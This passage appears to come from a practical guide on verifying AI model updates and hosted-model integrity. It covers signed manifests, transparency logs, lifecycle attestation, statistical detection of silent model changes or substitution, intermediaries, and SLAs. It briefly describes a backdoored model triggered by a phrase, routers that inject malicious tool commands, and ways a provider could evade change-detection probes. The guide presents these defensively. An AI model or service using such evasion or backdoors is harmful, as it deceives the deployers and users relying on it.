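Dividing the exchange into many small steps does not help. In 1980, Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot have a guaranteed fair exchange without a trusted third party. Applied to a model update, the argument in Pagnia and colleagues' account starts by supposing that a fair protocol exists:

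1. The protocol has to end, so there is some round n in which the vendor first obtains enough evidence to prove receipt.
2. The deployer doesn't trust the vendor to send the update afterwards, so it takes part in round n only if it already has the whole update from an earlier round.
3. Before round n, therefore, the deployer has the update and the vendor cannot prove it. The deployer can stop there, so the protocol was not fair after all.

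A more reliable network would not remove the need for a party everyone trusts. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange requires one even in a synchronous model, where messages arrive within a known time.

Companies with a contract can often accept less than guaranteed fairness. Pagnia and colleagues describe a weaker form, in which each side can prove to a court that it followed the agreed steps, and the court remedies any unfairness. They warn that lawsuits are expensive and that in most countries it is unclear what proof a court would accept. With a regular supplier, it may be enough to agree that the deployer will sign an acknowledgement within two days and that, if it doesn't, the vendor will resend the update through a third party.

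### An exchange with a trusted third party

The simplest solution is for both sides to give their items to a third party, which checks them and passes them on. With large models, that party would have to handle a lot of data. Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, reduced its work to handling a key. The following steps are based on the description by Kim, Park and Baek, in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*, with a vendor as the sender and a deployer as the recipient:

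1. The vendor encrypts the release with a new key and chooses a unique label for the exchange. It sends the deployer the encrypted release and the label, with its signature on both and on the deployer's name.
2. The deployer checks the signature and returns its own signature on the encrypted release, the label and the vendor's name. It cannot read the release yet.
3. The vendor sends the key and the label to the third party, with a signature.
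4. The third party publishes the key, with its own signature on the key, the label and both names. The deployer fetches the key and decrypts the release.
5. The vendor fetches the third party's signed confirmation and keeps it with the deployer's signature from step 2.

If the vendor denies sending the release, the deployer gives a judge the release, the encrypted copy, the key, the label, the vendor's signature from step 1 and the third party's confirmation. The judge checks both signatures and confirms that the key decrypts the encrypted copy to the release. If the deployer denies receiving it, the vendor presents the same items, with the deployer's signature in place of the vendor's.

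Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to test this reasoning. They proved that the judge can reach the right conclusion from the evidence alone, without a record of the network traffic, even though either side may quit at any time. The vendor's evidence is a little weaker than the deployer's because it shows that the deployer could have fetched the key, not that it did. But the deployer has good reason to fetch the key, since it must have the key to read the release and to win any dispute over who sent it.

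Kim and colleagues found a way for the vendor to cheat. After step 2, the vendor could wait until the deployer gives up and deletes the encrypted release, and then deposit the key. The vendor would then have complete evidence that the deployer received the release, even though the deployer can no longer read it.

With a single deadline, the vendor could still deposit the key a minute before it and disrupt the deployer's connection until the third party takes the key down. Kim and colleagues therefore let the deployer set an earlier deadline for the deposit in its signed receipt. If the vendor has to deposit the key by noon on Friday and the third party keeps it available until noon on Monday, the deployer has at least three days to fetch it. All three parties need clocks that roughly agree.

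Publishing the key also lets anyone who copied the encrypted release open it. This would matter for a model that the vendor sells, but not for an open-weight model. Kim and colleagues' solution is to publish a value from which only the intended recipient can compute the key.

Routine updates may not need even this much third-party work. *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (Zhou and Gollmann, 1997) describes a version that involves the third party only if one side does not get the evidence it expects.

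### How to check what a transparency log contains

A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove them. It gives the supplier and the recipient evidence that neither of them controls. Many logs use a Merkle tree, the structure Sentry uses to hash model weights.

Suppose a log has four entries, each a vendor's signed statement about one release. In the table, H(x, y) means the SHA-256 digest of x and y joined together.

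| Part of the tree | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Digest of each entry | a = H(release 4), b = H(release 5), c = H(release 6), d = H(release 7) |
| Digest of each pair | p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d) |
| Root | r = H(p, q) |

The operator signs the root, r. Changing any entry changes r, so the operator's old signature would no longer match.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. For release 6, it consists of the entry's position and the digests d and p. The deployer computes c from its own copy of the statement, q from c and d, and r from p and q, then checks the operator's signature on r. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) specifies this order for a standard form of log receipt. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing about 20 digests, or 640 bytes, for a million entries.

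A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the deployer saved the root, H(p, c), when the log had three entries. The proof consists of c, d and p. The deployer checks that H(p, c) equals the saved root and that H(p, H(c, d)) equals the new one. Both calculations use the same p and c, so the first three entries have not changed. If the operator had replaced the statement about release 5, p would be different and the check would fail.

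A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log, showing the deployer one that includes release 7 and the vendor one that does not. Each version could pass its own consistency checks, so the deployer and vendor would discover the difference only if they or an outside monitor compared the signed roots.

As with Sigstore's log, an entry that a thief signed exposes the theft only if somebody is watching the log.

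### Timestamps and signed receipts

A date typed by the signer is poor evidence of when a document existed. A trusted timestamping service instead takes the document's digest, adds the current time and signs both, without needing to see the document itself.

A timestamp shows that a document existed by the stated time, but the document could be much older. To show that a record is recent, its author can include something nobody could have predicted, such as the latest root hash of a busy public log. If a record contains a root hash published at 09:00 and has a timestamp of 09:20, its author finished it between those times. The deployer still relies on the timestamping service's clock and honesty, so important records should have timestamps from two services.

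Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, combine signatures, logs and times in one standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in June 2026. It covers any signed statement about a product, such as a release notice, a scan result or an approval. For a model release, it could work like this:

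1. The vendor signs a statement that version 7 has a certain manifest digest. If a statement is too large or sensitive to share, the vendor can sign and submit only its digest.
2. The log service checks the signature and its own published rules for accepting statements.
3. It adds the statement to the log and records the time.
4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log includes the statement.
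5. The vendor attaches the receipt and sends both to the deployer, which can check them offline if it already has the service's public key.

In this standard, a "receipt" proves that the log service recorded the statement, not that the deployer received the model. Proof of delivery would require the deployer to sign and register its own statement, which it could refuse to do. The standard therefore makes evidence easier to preserve but does not solve the fair-exchange problem.

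If a vendor learns of a fault in a release, the standard recommends registering a new statement about the same product. The earlier statement stays in the log, so anyone can see when the warning was recorded. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest vendor can still register false statements, but it cannot easily hide them later. The vendor can also register one statement with several services, so that resolving a dispute does not depend on a single operator.

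### What to write in an update record

The deployer should keep a record for every release it considers, including those it rejects.

| Field | What to write | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The repository or vendor address, and any mirror | Where did the files come from? |
| Revision | The full commit identifier and the publisher's version label | Which release did staff request? |
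| Manifest digest | The complete SHA-256 digest of the manifest | Exactly which files arrived? |
| Signer | The identity in the signature, and where staff learned which identity to expect | Who released the files? |
| Time | When staff downloaded, checked, approved, installed and removed the release, with the time zone | Was it in use when the fault occurred? |
| Check results | Each result, the tool and its version, and any warning that staff overruled | What did the deployer know when it accepted the release? |
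| Approver | A named person, that person's reasons and signature | Who accepted it? |
| Machines | Each machine, the digest it loaded, and when it started and stopped | Which services did it affect? |

The approver should sign the record before installation. Staff can then add an entry each time a machine loads the model, and correct mistakes with new entries instead of changing old ones. The people who install models should not be able to edit the stored records. The deployer can also have an outside service timestamp a digest of each record to guard against later changes by anyone else in the company.

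The deployer also needs to keep the files, the signature bundle, the log receipt, and the keys or certificates required to check them. A digest can identify a faulty model, but reproducing the fault requires the model files. If a signature was timestamped before its certificate expired, it remains usable as evidence afterwards.

Signing and logging records can be fast. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) signed and logged requests that language models make to outside tools. Checking a request took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. Model updates are much rarer than tool requests, so the extra time would hardly matter.

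An update record works well with a bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Companies use software bills of materials to find products that contain a faulty library. A bill of materials for AI also covers models and their parts. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* notes that the machine-learning version of CycloneDX, a format for these lists, covers model components, and that a draft submitted to the IETF records digests of the original weights, the quantised copy and the conversion tool.

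The bill of materials describes what is in a release, and the update record describes what the deployer did with it. Both should contain the manifest digest. If a publisher announces a fault in an adapter, staff can search the bills of materials for releases that use it, then use the update records to find the machines running those releases.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep records. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that builds a recruitment system on another developer's model. The company is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the developer. Its update records can show which version it used, but not details that the developer never disclosed.

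### Atlas and records of a model's whole life

A deployer's own records begin when an update arrives. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes keeping records from preparing training data through training and evaluation to deployment.

At each stage, a program computes digests of all inputs and outputs. The work runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates it from the machine's operator and can produce signed evidence of which software ran. When the stage ends, the program signs a record of the inputs, outputs and operations. The record also contains digests of the records for those inputs, which link the stages in a chain. The prototype stores the records in a modified version of Sigstore's log.

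Someone checking a finished model first checks who signed the records and whether the files match the expected digests. They then check that each stage ran the expected software, following the records back as far as their policy requires. These checks could reveal that a contractor skipped a required stage of training, which a signature on the finished weights would not show.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas during further training of two models, the older language model BERT and a model for ranking search results. Atlas added less than 8% to the training time. They describe these tests as preliminary, and both models are far smaller than today's leading ones.

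The main gap is in hardware evidence. The prototype collects it from the processor, but GPUs do most of the computation in training large models, and support for equivalent evidence from GPUs was still incomplete. Atlas also depends on the log operator and the verifier being honest, and the prototype runs its verification program alongside the training it checks. A deployer that wants to rely on Atlas in a dispute should run the verification itself or appoint an independent party to do it.

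### A vendor denies shipping a faulty version

In a hypothetical dispute, an insurance company installs version 7 of a vendor's model on 3 March. On 20 March, staff find that the model recommends paying any claim that contains a certain phrase. The vendor denies shipping a model with this fault and accuses the insurer of altering the files.

The insurer has the files, the vendor's signed manifest and a log receipt from 2 March. An arbitrator can settle the main question in four steps:

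1. Compute the digest of every file and compare it with the manifest.
2. Check the signature with a key that both sides agree belonged to the vendor.
3. Check the log receipt, and ask an outside monitor whether its copy of the log contains the same entry.
4. Run the files with the recorded settings and submit the claim several times, because a model's answers can vary.

If the digests match, the signature is valid and the fault appears, the vendor's accusation fails. The arbitrator still doesn't know whether the vendor caused the fault deliberately. To show that the fault affected real claims, the insurer also needs records that the machines handling those claims had loaded the same files.

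With less evidence, the result could be different:

| What the insurer kept | What the arbitrator can establish | What the vendor can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Files, signed manifest and log receipt | Somebody with the vendor's key signed the faulty files by 2 March | A thief already had the key |
| Signed manifest, but no files | Somebody with the vendor's key signed a release with these digests | Nobody has shown that the release was faulty |
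| Files and the insurer's own download log | The insurer now has faulty files | The insurer altered them or got them elsewhere |
| Signed original, and a quantised copy that ran | The vendor's key signed the original | The conversion caused the fault |

Other customers may have some of the missing evidence. If three of them independently downloaded version 7 from the vendor and their digests match the insurer's, the vendor will find it hard to argue that the insurer altered its copy. To check the quantised copy, the arbitrator can test the original and repeat the conversion.

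Suppose the vendor then claims that it sent a repaired version on 10 March and the insurer ignored it. A log entry can show that the vendor had signed the repaired version by that date, but not that the insurer received it. Without the insurer's acknowledgement or a third party's confirmation, the arbitrator may be unable to decide.

### Shared accounts, stolen keys and privacy

Shared accounts weaken a record even if nobody has changed it. If six employees use an account called "ml-admin", its signature shows only that one of the six approved an update, and each can blame the others. Approvers therefore need individual accounts and keys. Requiring a second person's signature on high-risk updates makes it harder for either signer to deny the decision.

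A stolen key creates doubt about who made a signature, and a party that regrets signing something can falsely claim a theft. In the insurance dispute, the vendor might announce on 25 March that a thief had taken its key on 1 March. The log receipt from 2 March would not disprove this, so the arbitrator would have to look at other evidence, such as whether the vendor announced version 7 on its website, sent the same files to other customers or charged for them.

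If the vendor instead dates the theft to 10 March, the receipt shows that the signature already existed. Both sides should therefore get independent timestamps when they sign, and report a suspected theft as soon as they discover it.

Public logs can reveal more than a deployer intends. An entry might show which model a company runs and how long it took to install a security fix, which would help an attacker. Steele and colleagues point out that a receipt can reveal the number of entries in a log. If a log contained only notices of security breaches, the receipt for a new notice would show how many had come before it.

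Logging only a digest does not always hide which model an entry refers to, because the manifest digest of an open-weight model is public and anyone could recognise it. The deployer can instead add a long random value to its private update record and log the digest of the whole record. Outsiders then cannot identify the model, but in a dispute the deployer can disclose the record, including the random value, to prove the match. It should keep employees' names out of public entries, because nobody can delete those entries later.

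## Watch for changes in a model that the vendor hosts

A deployer that uses a vendor-hosted model has no files to check against a digest, and the vendor can change a great deal behind the model's name:

| What can change | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor retrains the model or puts another one in its place |
| Precision | The vendor switches to a quantised copy that costs less to run |
| System prompt | The vendor rewrites the standing instructions that it adds to every request |
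| Routing | At busy times, some requests go to a smaller model |
| Serving software and hardware | New code or a different chip rounds numbers differently |

Some of these changes are accidents, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues point out in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and the problem went unnoticed for weeks. That year, rogue employees or faulty updates also altered the system prompt of the chatbot Grok three times.

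### Fixed names and moving aliases

A vendor's model name can refer to one fixed version, often called a snapshot, or be an alias that the vendor moves to newer versions. Using a snapshot's name is the closest a deployer can get to pinning a vendor-hosted model.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version. Anthropic stopped putting dates in model names with the 4.6 generation. It promises not to update the weights or configuration behind any model ID and to release each new version under a new ID. In 2025, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* stated that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and advised customers to use specific versions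 in production.

Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the logic that selects each word. These can change even if the model's name stays the same, and Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently. The page gives customers no way to check that the weights have stayed the same.

OpenAI offers many models under both a short name and a dated one, such as "gpt-5" and "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Some of its other names end in "latest", such as "daybreak-blue-latest", which OpenAI's *Changelog* lists under 7 August 2026. A deployer should assume that a "latest" name can be switched to a newer version. OpenAI's deprecation policy covers the retirement of models, but not whether anything behind a dated name can change before the model is retired.

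### How much notice vendors give before retirement

A deployer can keep a downloaded model indefinitely, but a fixed name for a hosted model stops working when the vendor retires that model.

| Vendor | Type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publicly released | 60 days |
| OpenAI | Generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image models | 3 months |
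| OpenAI | Previews | Much shorter, for example 2 weeks |

Vendors can shorten these notice periods. The 60 days come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, but an earlier version of that page promised at least six months. OpenAI may give less notice when it has safety or compliance concerns. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down five dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, half the minimum for generally available models, and its page gives no reason.

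A deployer should therefore be able to test and adopt a replacement within 60 days. OpenAI's interface lists a shutdown date for models due to retire, so a program can check for one daily. Deployers that use a model through a cloud platform should look up that platform's shutdown dates, which may differ from the developer's.

### Detecting a change is a statistical test

An unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time, so a deployer cannot detect a change by checking whether two answers match, as it would with two digests. It first has to collect a baseline set of replies while it is satisfied with the model, ideally just after the acceptance tests. It then sends the same prompts at intervals and raises an alarm if the new replies differ from the baseline by more than a set threshold.

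Lowering the threshold catches more real changes but also causes more false alarms. Sending more requests reduces both errors but costs more. Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 88 false alarms a year for each model if the test runs every hour. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts this to about one a year, if chance errors in successive checks are independent.

A baseline has the same weakness as a first digest. If the vendor was already serving a different model when the deployer collected the baseline, every later check will match.

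### Tracking the probabilities of one word

Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some vendors' interfaces return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to detect changes. Its method sends the single letter "x" as the prompt and requests only one token in reply.

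The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because the server processes requests in groups and may use different chips. The test therefore compares averages. Suppose ten baseline replies give one token an average log probability of −0.51 and another −1.80, and ten new replies give them −0.58 and −1.65. The average difference is (0.07 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.11. To find out whether chance could explain it, the program shuffles all 20 replies into two random groups of ten, calculates the difference again, and repeats this many times. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference of 0.11 or more, the model has probably changed.

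Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the test could detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by training them slightly further, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. They scored each test by how well it separated altered models from originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Score on TinyChange | Smallest share of removed weights it reliably detected | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
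|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of longer answers | 0.67 | 50% | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of further training, in which the model learns from one example. All three tests were much worse at detecting LoRA training, the usual way to make an adapter. In one of the models, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The tests might therefore miss a lightly trained adapter that a vendor adds.

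The method's main limitation is that few interfaces return probabilities. On OpenRouter, a routing service for models from more than 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) that responded returned them. A vendor could also recognise the prompt "x" and answer it from an unchanged copy of the model, although varying the prompts would make this harder.

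Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the files are public. They set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms but could not confirm the changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

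### When the interface returns only text

In their 2026 study, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoid the need for probabilities by searching for prompts for which the model has two equally likely first tokens. At the lowest temperature, which controls randomness, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but when two are tied it gives sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the tokens appears.

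The method, called B3IT, samples each of five such prompts 50 times for the baseline and three times for each check. Three samples from one prompt can mislead, because if the model has not changed and the two tokens are equally likely, all three will be the same token a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). This would happen with all five prompts at once only about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵), so the test averages their results.

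On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best older method that used only text scored 0.61 at the same cost. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who had not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and received answers from the new one.

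The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They left out the more expensive endpoints, and the method failed on two models because the provider hid the reasoning before the answer. Deployers that use a leading vendor's reasoning models may have the same problem.

### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A provider can also save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts one request in ten, an average over all the answers hardly changes.

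Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor needs that model's weights, so the method works for an open-weight model that another company hosts but not for GPT or Claude. It has four steps:

1. Send 200 different prompts to the provider and save the answers.
2. Run the genuine model locally and calculate how surprising it finds each answer. The score is the actual surprise minus the expected surprise, divided by the standard deviation. If an answer has a surprise of 54 where the model expects 40, with a standard deviation of 4, it scores 3.5.
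3. Adjust for the provider's settings. An honest provider may use a different temperature, which makes all the answers more or less surprising together. The program finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was five out of 200. The highest false-alarm rate on any of 26 ordinary endpoints was 6.9%. The share of substitutions detected depended on which model took the place of Qwen3.8-27B:

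| Substitute | Detected when it answers 10% of requests | Detected when it answers 25% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 0% | 7% |

The test is therefore good at detecting an unrelated model but can miss the previous release. This is a serious gap for a deployer concerned about updates, because a provider that never installed the new version would still be serving the previous one. An audit costs less than $0.16 in provider charges and takes up to eight minutes on a GPU, so a deployer can afford to repeat it with more prompts, although more prompts did not help with the last model in the table.

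An alarm can also have an innocent cause. One endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt triggered the alarm in 99% of audits with long answers.

Earlier methods were not designed for mixtures like these. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in *Real Money, Fake Models*, using servers whose models they knew. LLMmap, which matches answers to a library of known models, missed 5% of substitutions and Model Equality Testing missed 19%, both with false-alarm rates below 5%. In those trials the substitute answered every request. When Mei and colleagues diverted only 10% of requests to a substitute and allowed for legitimate differences in settings, their version of Model Equality Testing detected nothing with the same 200 requests.

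### Resellers and routing services

Many deployers reach a model through an intermediary, such as a reseller or a routing service that offers many vendors' models through one account. The deployer's TLS connection ends at the intermediary, as it does at an inspection proxy, so the intermediary can read or change requests and answers, and can switch to a different model.

The most recent measurement, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 intermediaries that sold OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times through the intermediary and compared the results with those from the vendor's own service.

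Nine of the 20 gave significantly different results for at least one model. These included seven of the ten that charged less than the vendor and two of the ten that charged the same or more. At two of the cheaper ones, Claude Opus 5 answered about 41% of the questions correctly, compared with at least 99% when the researchers used Anthropic directly. The sample was small and not random, so the link with price could be chance (p = 0.07).

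The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Six of the nine services still differed, three no longer did, and two others had started to. One of those two charged the vendor's full price. A deployer that checks an intermediary only when signing up could miss such a change.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a vendor is honest. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

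They also found problems that checking answer quality would not reveal. Four intermediaries returned requests to use a tool even though the researchers had switched tools off. Five reported thousands more input tokens than the vendor did for identical requests. In one case the vendor counted 36 tokens and the intermediary counted 4,416. Hidden instructions or false accounting might explain the difference. The researchers could check the account balance at one of the five, and they confirmed that this intermediary charged for the extra tokens.

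Wu and colleagues found no malicious content in 3,332 answers to ordinary requests about code and software setup. A larger study of 428 routing services did find attacks. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), nine services inserted malicious tool commands and 18 misused customers' credentials. The results are compatible because Wu and colleagues did not run tools or send credentials that an attacker could steal.

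Older measurements support this. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained a program to recognise models by their answers. It correctly identified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service, but fewer than half of those from three of the nine intermediaries that sold GPT-5.

A deployer can avoid these risks by buying directly from the vendor. If it needs an intermediary, it should send the same sample of requests to both and compare the answers and token counts. Its software should also refuse any tool command that the deployer has not allowed.

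### What attested hardware could prove

Processors that sign a record of what they load could also provide evidence about a vendor's servers:

1. The vendor runs the model in a trusted execution environment, as Atlas does with training. The hardware measures the serving software, and that software computes the digest of the weights as it loads them.
2. The deployer sends a random number. The hardware signs this number, the measurements and the environment's public key, using a key locked inside the chip.
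3. The deployer checks the signature with the chip maker's certificate. The random number shows that the statement is new, and the deployer compares the measurements with the values it expects.
4. The deployer sends its request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the environment, which returns a signed answer.

For an open-weight model, the deployer can compare the digest with the one in the publisher's manifest. For a closed model, the deployer has nothing to compare the first digest with, but can check a month later whether the digest is still the same. That would settle whether the weights had changed, which the statistical tests can only estimate.

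Few services offer this so far. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) cites one from Phala Network, which runs models in trusted execution environments, and an open-source gateway from OpenGradient. It also presents AEGIS, which runs an intermediary's forwarding software in such an environment so that its operator cannot read or rewrite the traffic. AEGIS blocked all four attacks in the paper's tests. It protects the request on its way to the vendor but does not prove which model the vendor runs. None of the 20 intermediaries that Wu and colleagues tested supported anything similar through their ordinary interfaces.

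Attestation would still require the deployer to trust the chip maker and the chip's design, since researchers have extracted secrets from trusted execution environments by watching how programs use memory. Somebody also has to inspect the measured software, because an accurate measurement doesn't protect the deployer from software designed to deceive. If the measurements leave out the system prompt or the temperature, attestation won't reveal changes to them. As with Atlas, the evidence also has to cover the GPUs.

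### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but the vendor may not have acted in bad faith or broken a promise. New chips, a software upgrade or a different grouping of requests can also alter a model's output. One intermediary that Wu and colleagues flagged appeared to wrap each request in instructions for a coding assistant, which could explain the worse answers without any change of model.

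Staff can narrow down the cause in this order:

1. Repeat the check with the same prompts and settings, to rule out chance.
2. Confirm that the deployer's own software, prompts and settings have not changed.
3. Look for an announcement in the vendor's changelog, and find out whether the name in use is an alias.
4. If the model comes through an intermediary, send the same prompts directly to the vendor. If only the intermediary's answers have changed, the cause probably lies there.
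5. Run the acceptance tests again. A change that the monitor can detect may make no difference to the deployer's work, and a harmful one may justify switching to another model at once.
6. Ask the vendor what changed, and save the prompts, answers, settings and times.

The deployer's right to demand a remedy depends on what the vendor agreed to keep constant. If the vendor promised only to keep the weights the same, it would not break that promise by switching to a stricter safety classifier, even if the classifier blocked half of the deployer's requests.

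## What a service-level agreement can and cannot secure

A service-level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract that sets measurable targets for a service and the remedy if the vendor misses them. Vendors of hosted models set targets for how often the service responds and sometimes for how quickly. The SLA doesn't guarantee which model responds, and often the rest of the contract doesn't either.

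### What vendors promise

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) sets a monthly uptime target of 99.9% for Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Microsoft (2025) sets the same target for models it sells directly through Azure AI Foundry. Google's usual target for Gemini is 99.5%, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026. In a 30-day month, a 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes offline, and a 99.5% target allows 3.6 hours.

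AWS and Google also count failures differently. Suppose 4% of requests fail with a server error throughout the month. AWS averages the failure rate over the month, so uptime is 96% and the customer gets a credit of 25% of the month's charges. Google counts only periods of at least five minutes in which more than 5% of requests fail, so uptime is 100% and the customer gets no credit.

None of the three companies counts a bad answer as a failure. The faults that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 for weeks in 2025 would not have counted as downtime under these rules if the servers kept returning answers. AWS also excludes problems caused by "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model", so a customer might get no credit even if a bad update stopped the model from working.

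Microsoft and Google also set speed targets for customers who reserve capacity. Google's apply to only three models, all from the Gemini 2.5 family. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9% uptime for every model in this faster, more expensive service, but speed targets only for GPT-5.6 and older models. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, customers with an eligible enterprise agreement may get credits for missed speed targets. A speed target does not protect against substitution, because smaller models usually generate text faster and a vendor that switched to one might meet the target more easily.

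OpenAI's *Scale Tier* sells reserved capacity for "one specific model snapshot" with 99.9% uptime, but the uptime figure would be the same if another snapshot answered.

A vendor's general terms determine what a customer can claim for other failures. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no uptime target and offer the service "as is". The April 2026 version of OpenAI's services agreement for US government buyers includes a warranty that the service will match its documentation.

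| Terms | What the vendor promises | Remedy | Upper limit | Promise about the origin or integrity of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bedrock | 99.9% uptime | Credit of 10%, 25% or 100% | The month's charges in the affected region | None |
| Microsoft, Azure AI Foundry models | 99.9% uptime, and a speed target for reserved capacity | Credit of 10% or 25% | 25% of the month's fees | None |
| Google Cloud, Gemini | 99.5% uptime for most models, and a speed target for three with reserved capacity | Credit of 10%, 25% or 50% | Half the month's bill | None |
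| OpenAI, Fast mode | 99.9% uptime, and a speed target for older models | Credits under some enterprise agreements | Depends on the agreement | None |
| OpenAI, US government agreement | A service that matches its documentation | A claim for damages | 12 months' payments, with exceptions | Only what the documentation contains |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | No service target | A claim for damages, usually through arbitration | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | None |

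### An outage compared with a substitution

In an illustrative case, a deployer pays $20,000 a month for a hosted model. In April the service is offline for four hours, which makes uptime 99.4%, and the deployer gets a 10% credit, worth $2,000. In May the vendor sends every request to a cheaper model. Every request gets a reply, so uptime is 100% and the deployer gets no credit, even if the cheaper model's mistakes cost the deployer $300,000.

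The deployer could try to recover that loss under the main contract. If the contract limits liability to 12 months' fees, the deployer could recover at most $240,000. It might get much less, because the Anthropic and OpenAI terms generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

OpenAI's agreement lets the customer claim indirect losses as well if OpenAI fails to follow the security measures it has promised, an exception that could matter after tampering. The limit of 12 months' payments still applies unless the case involves something more serious, such as gross negligence or fraud.

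SLAs also differ in which failures they limit to credits. AWS makes credits the only remedy for any "non-performance, or other failure" to provide Bedrock, unless the main agreement provides otherwise. Google makes them the only remedy for missing the SLA's targets. A customer complaining about substitution therefore seems to have more scope to claim under Google's main agreement than under AWS's, although Google's may have its own limits.

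### Whether a promise in the documentation counts

Anthropic promises in its documentation to keep the model behind each ID fixed, but its commercial terms exclude every warranty they do not expressly contain. A customer would probably struggle to enforce the promise unless its contract incorporates the documentation page. Customers that depend on a fixed model should ask for the promise in the contract itself.

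OpenAI's warranty gives customers a stronger basis for a claim because it covers publicly available documentation. If that documentation describes a dated model name as a fixed version and OpenAI serves something else under that name, the customer can argue that OpenAI has broken the warranty. The customer would still have to show that the difference was material.

OpenAI can also change its services under the same agreement. It has to notify the customer only if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that makes the model answer differently without removing a function may not require notice.

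### Where contractual protection ends

A service-level agreement compensates the deployer only after the harm has happened. AWS normally applies credits to future bills, and Google can take up to 60 days to apply a credit it has agreed to. If an altered model has deleted records or sent customer data to an attacker, the deployer can at best recover money.

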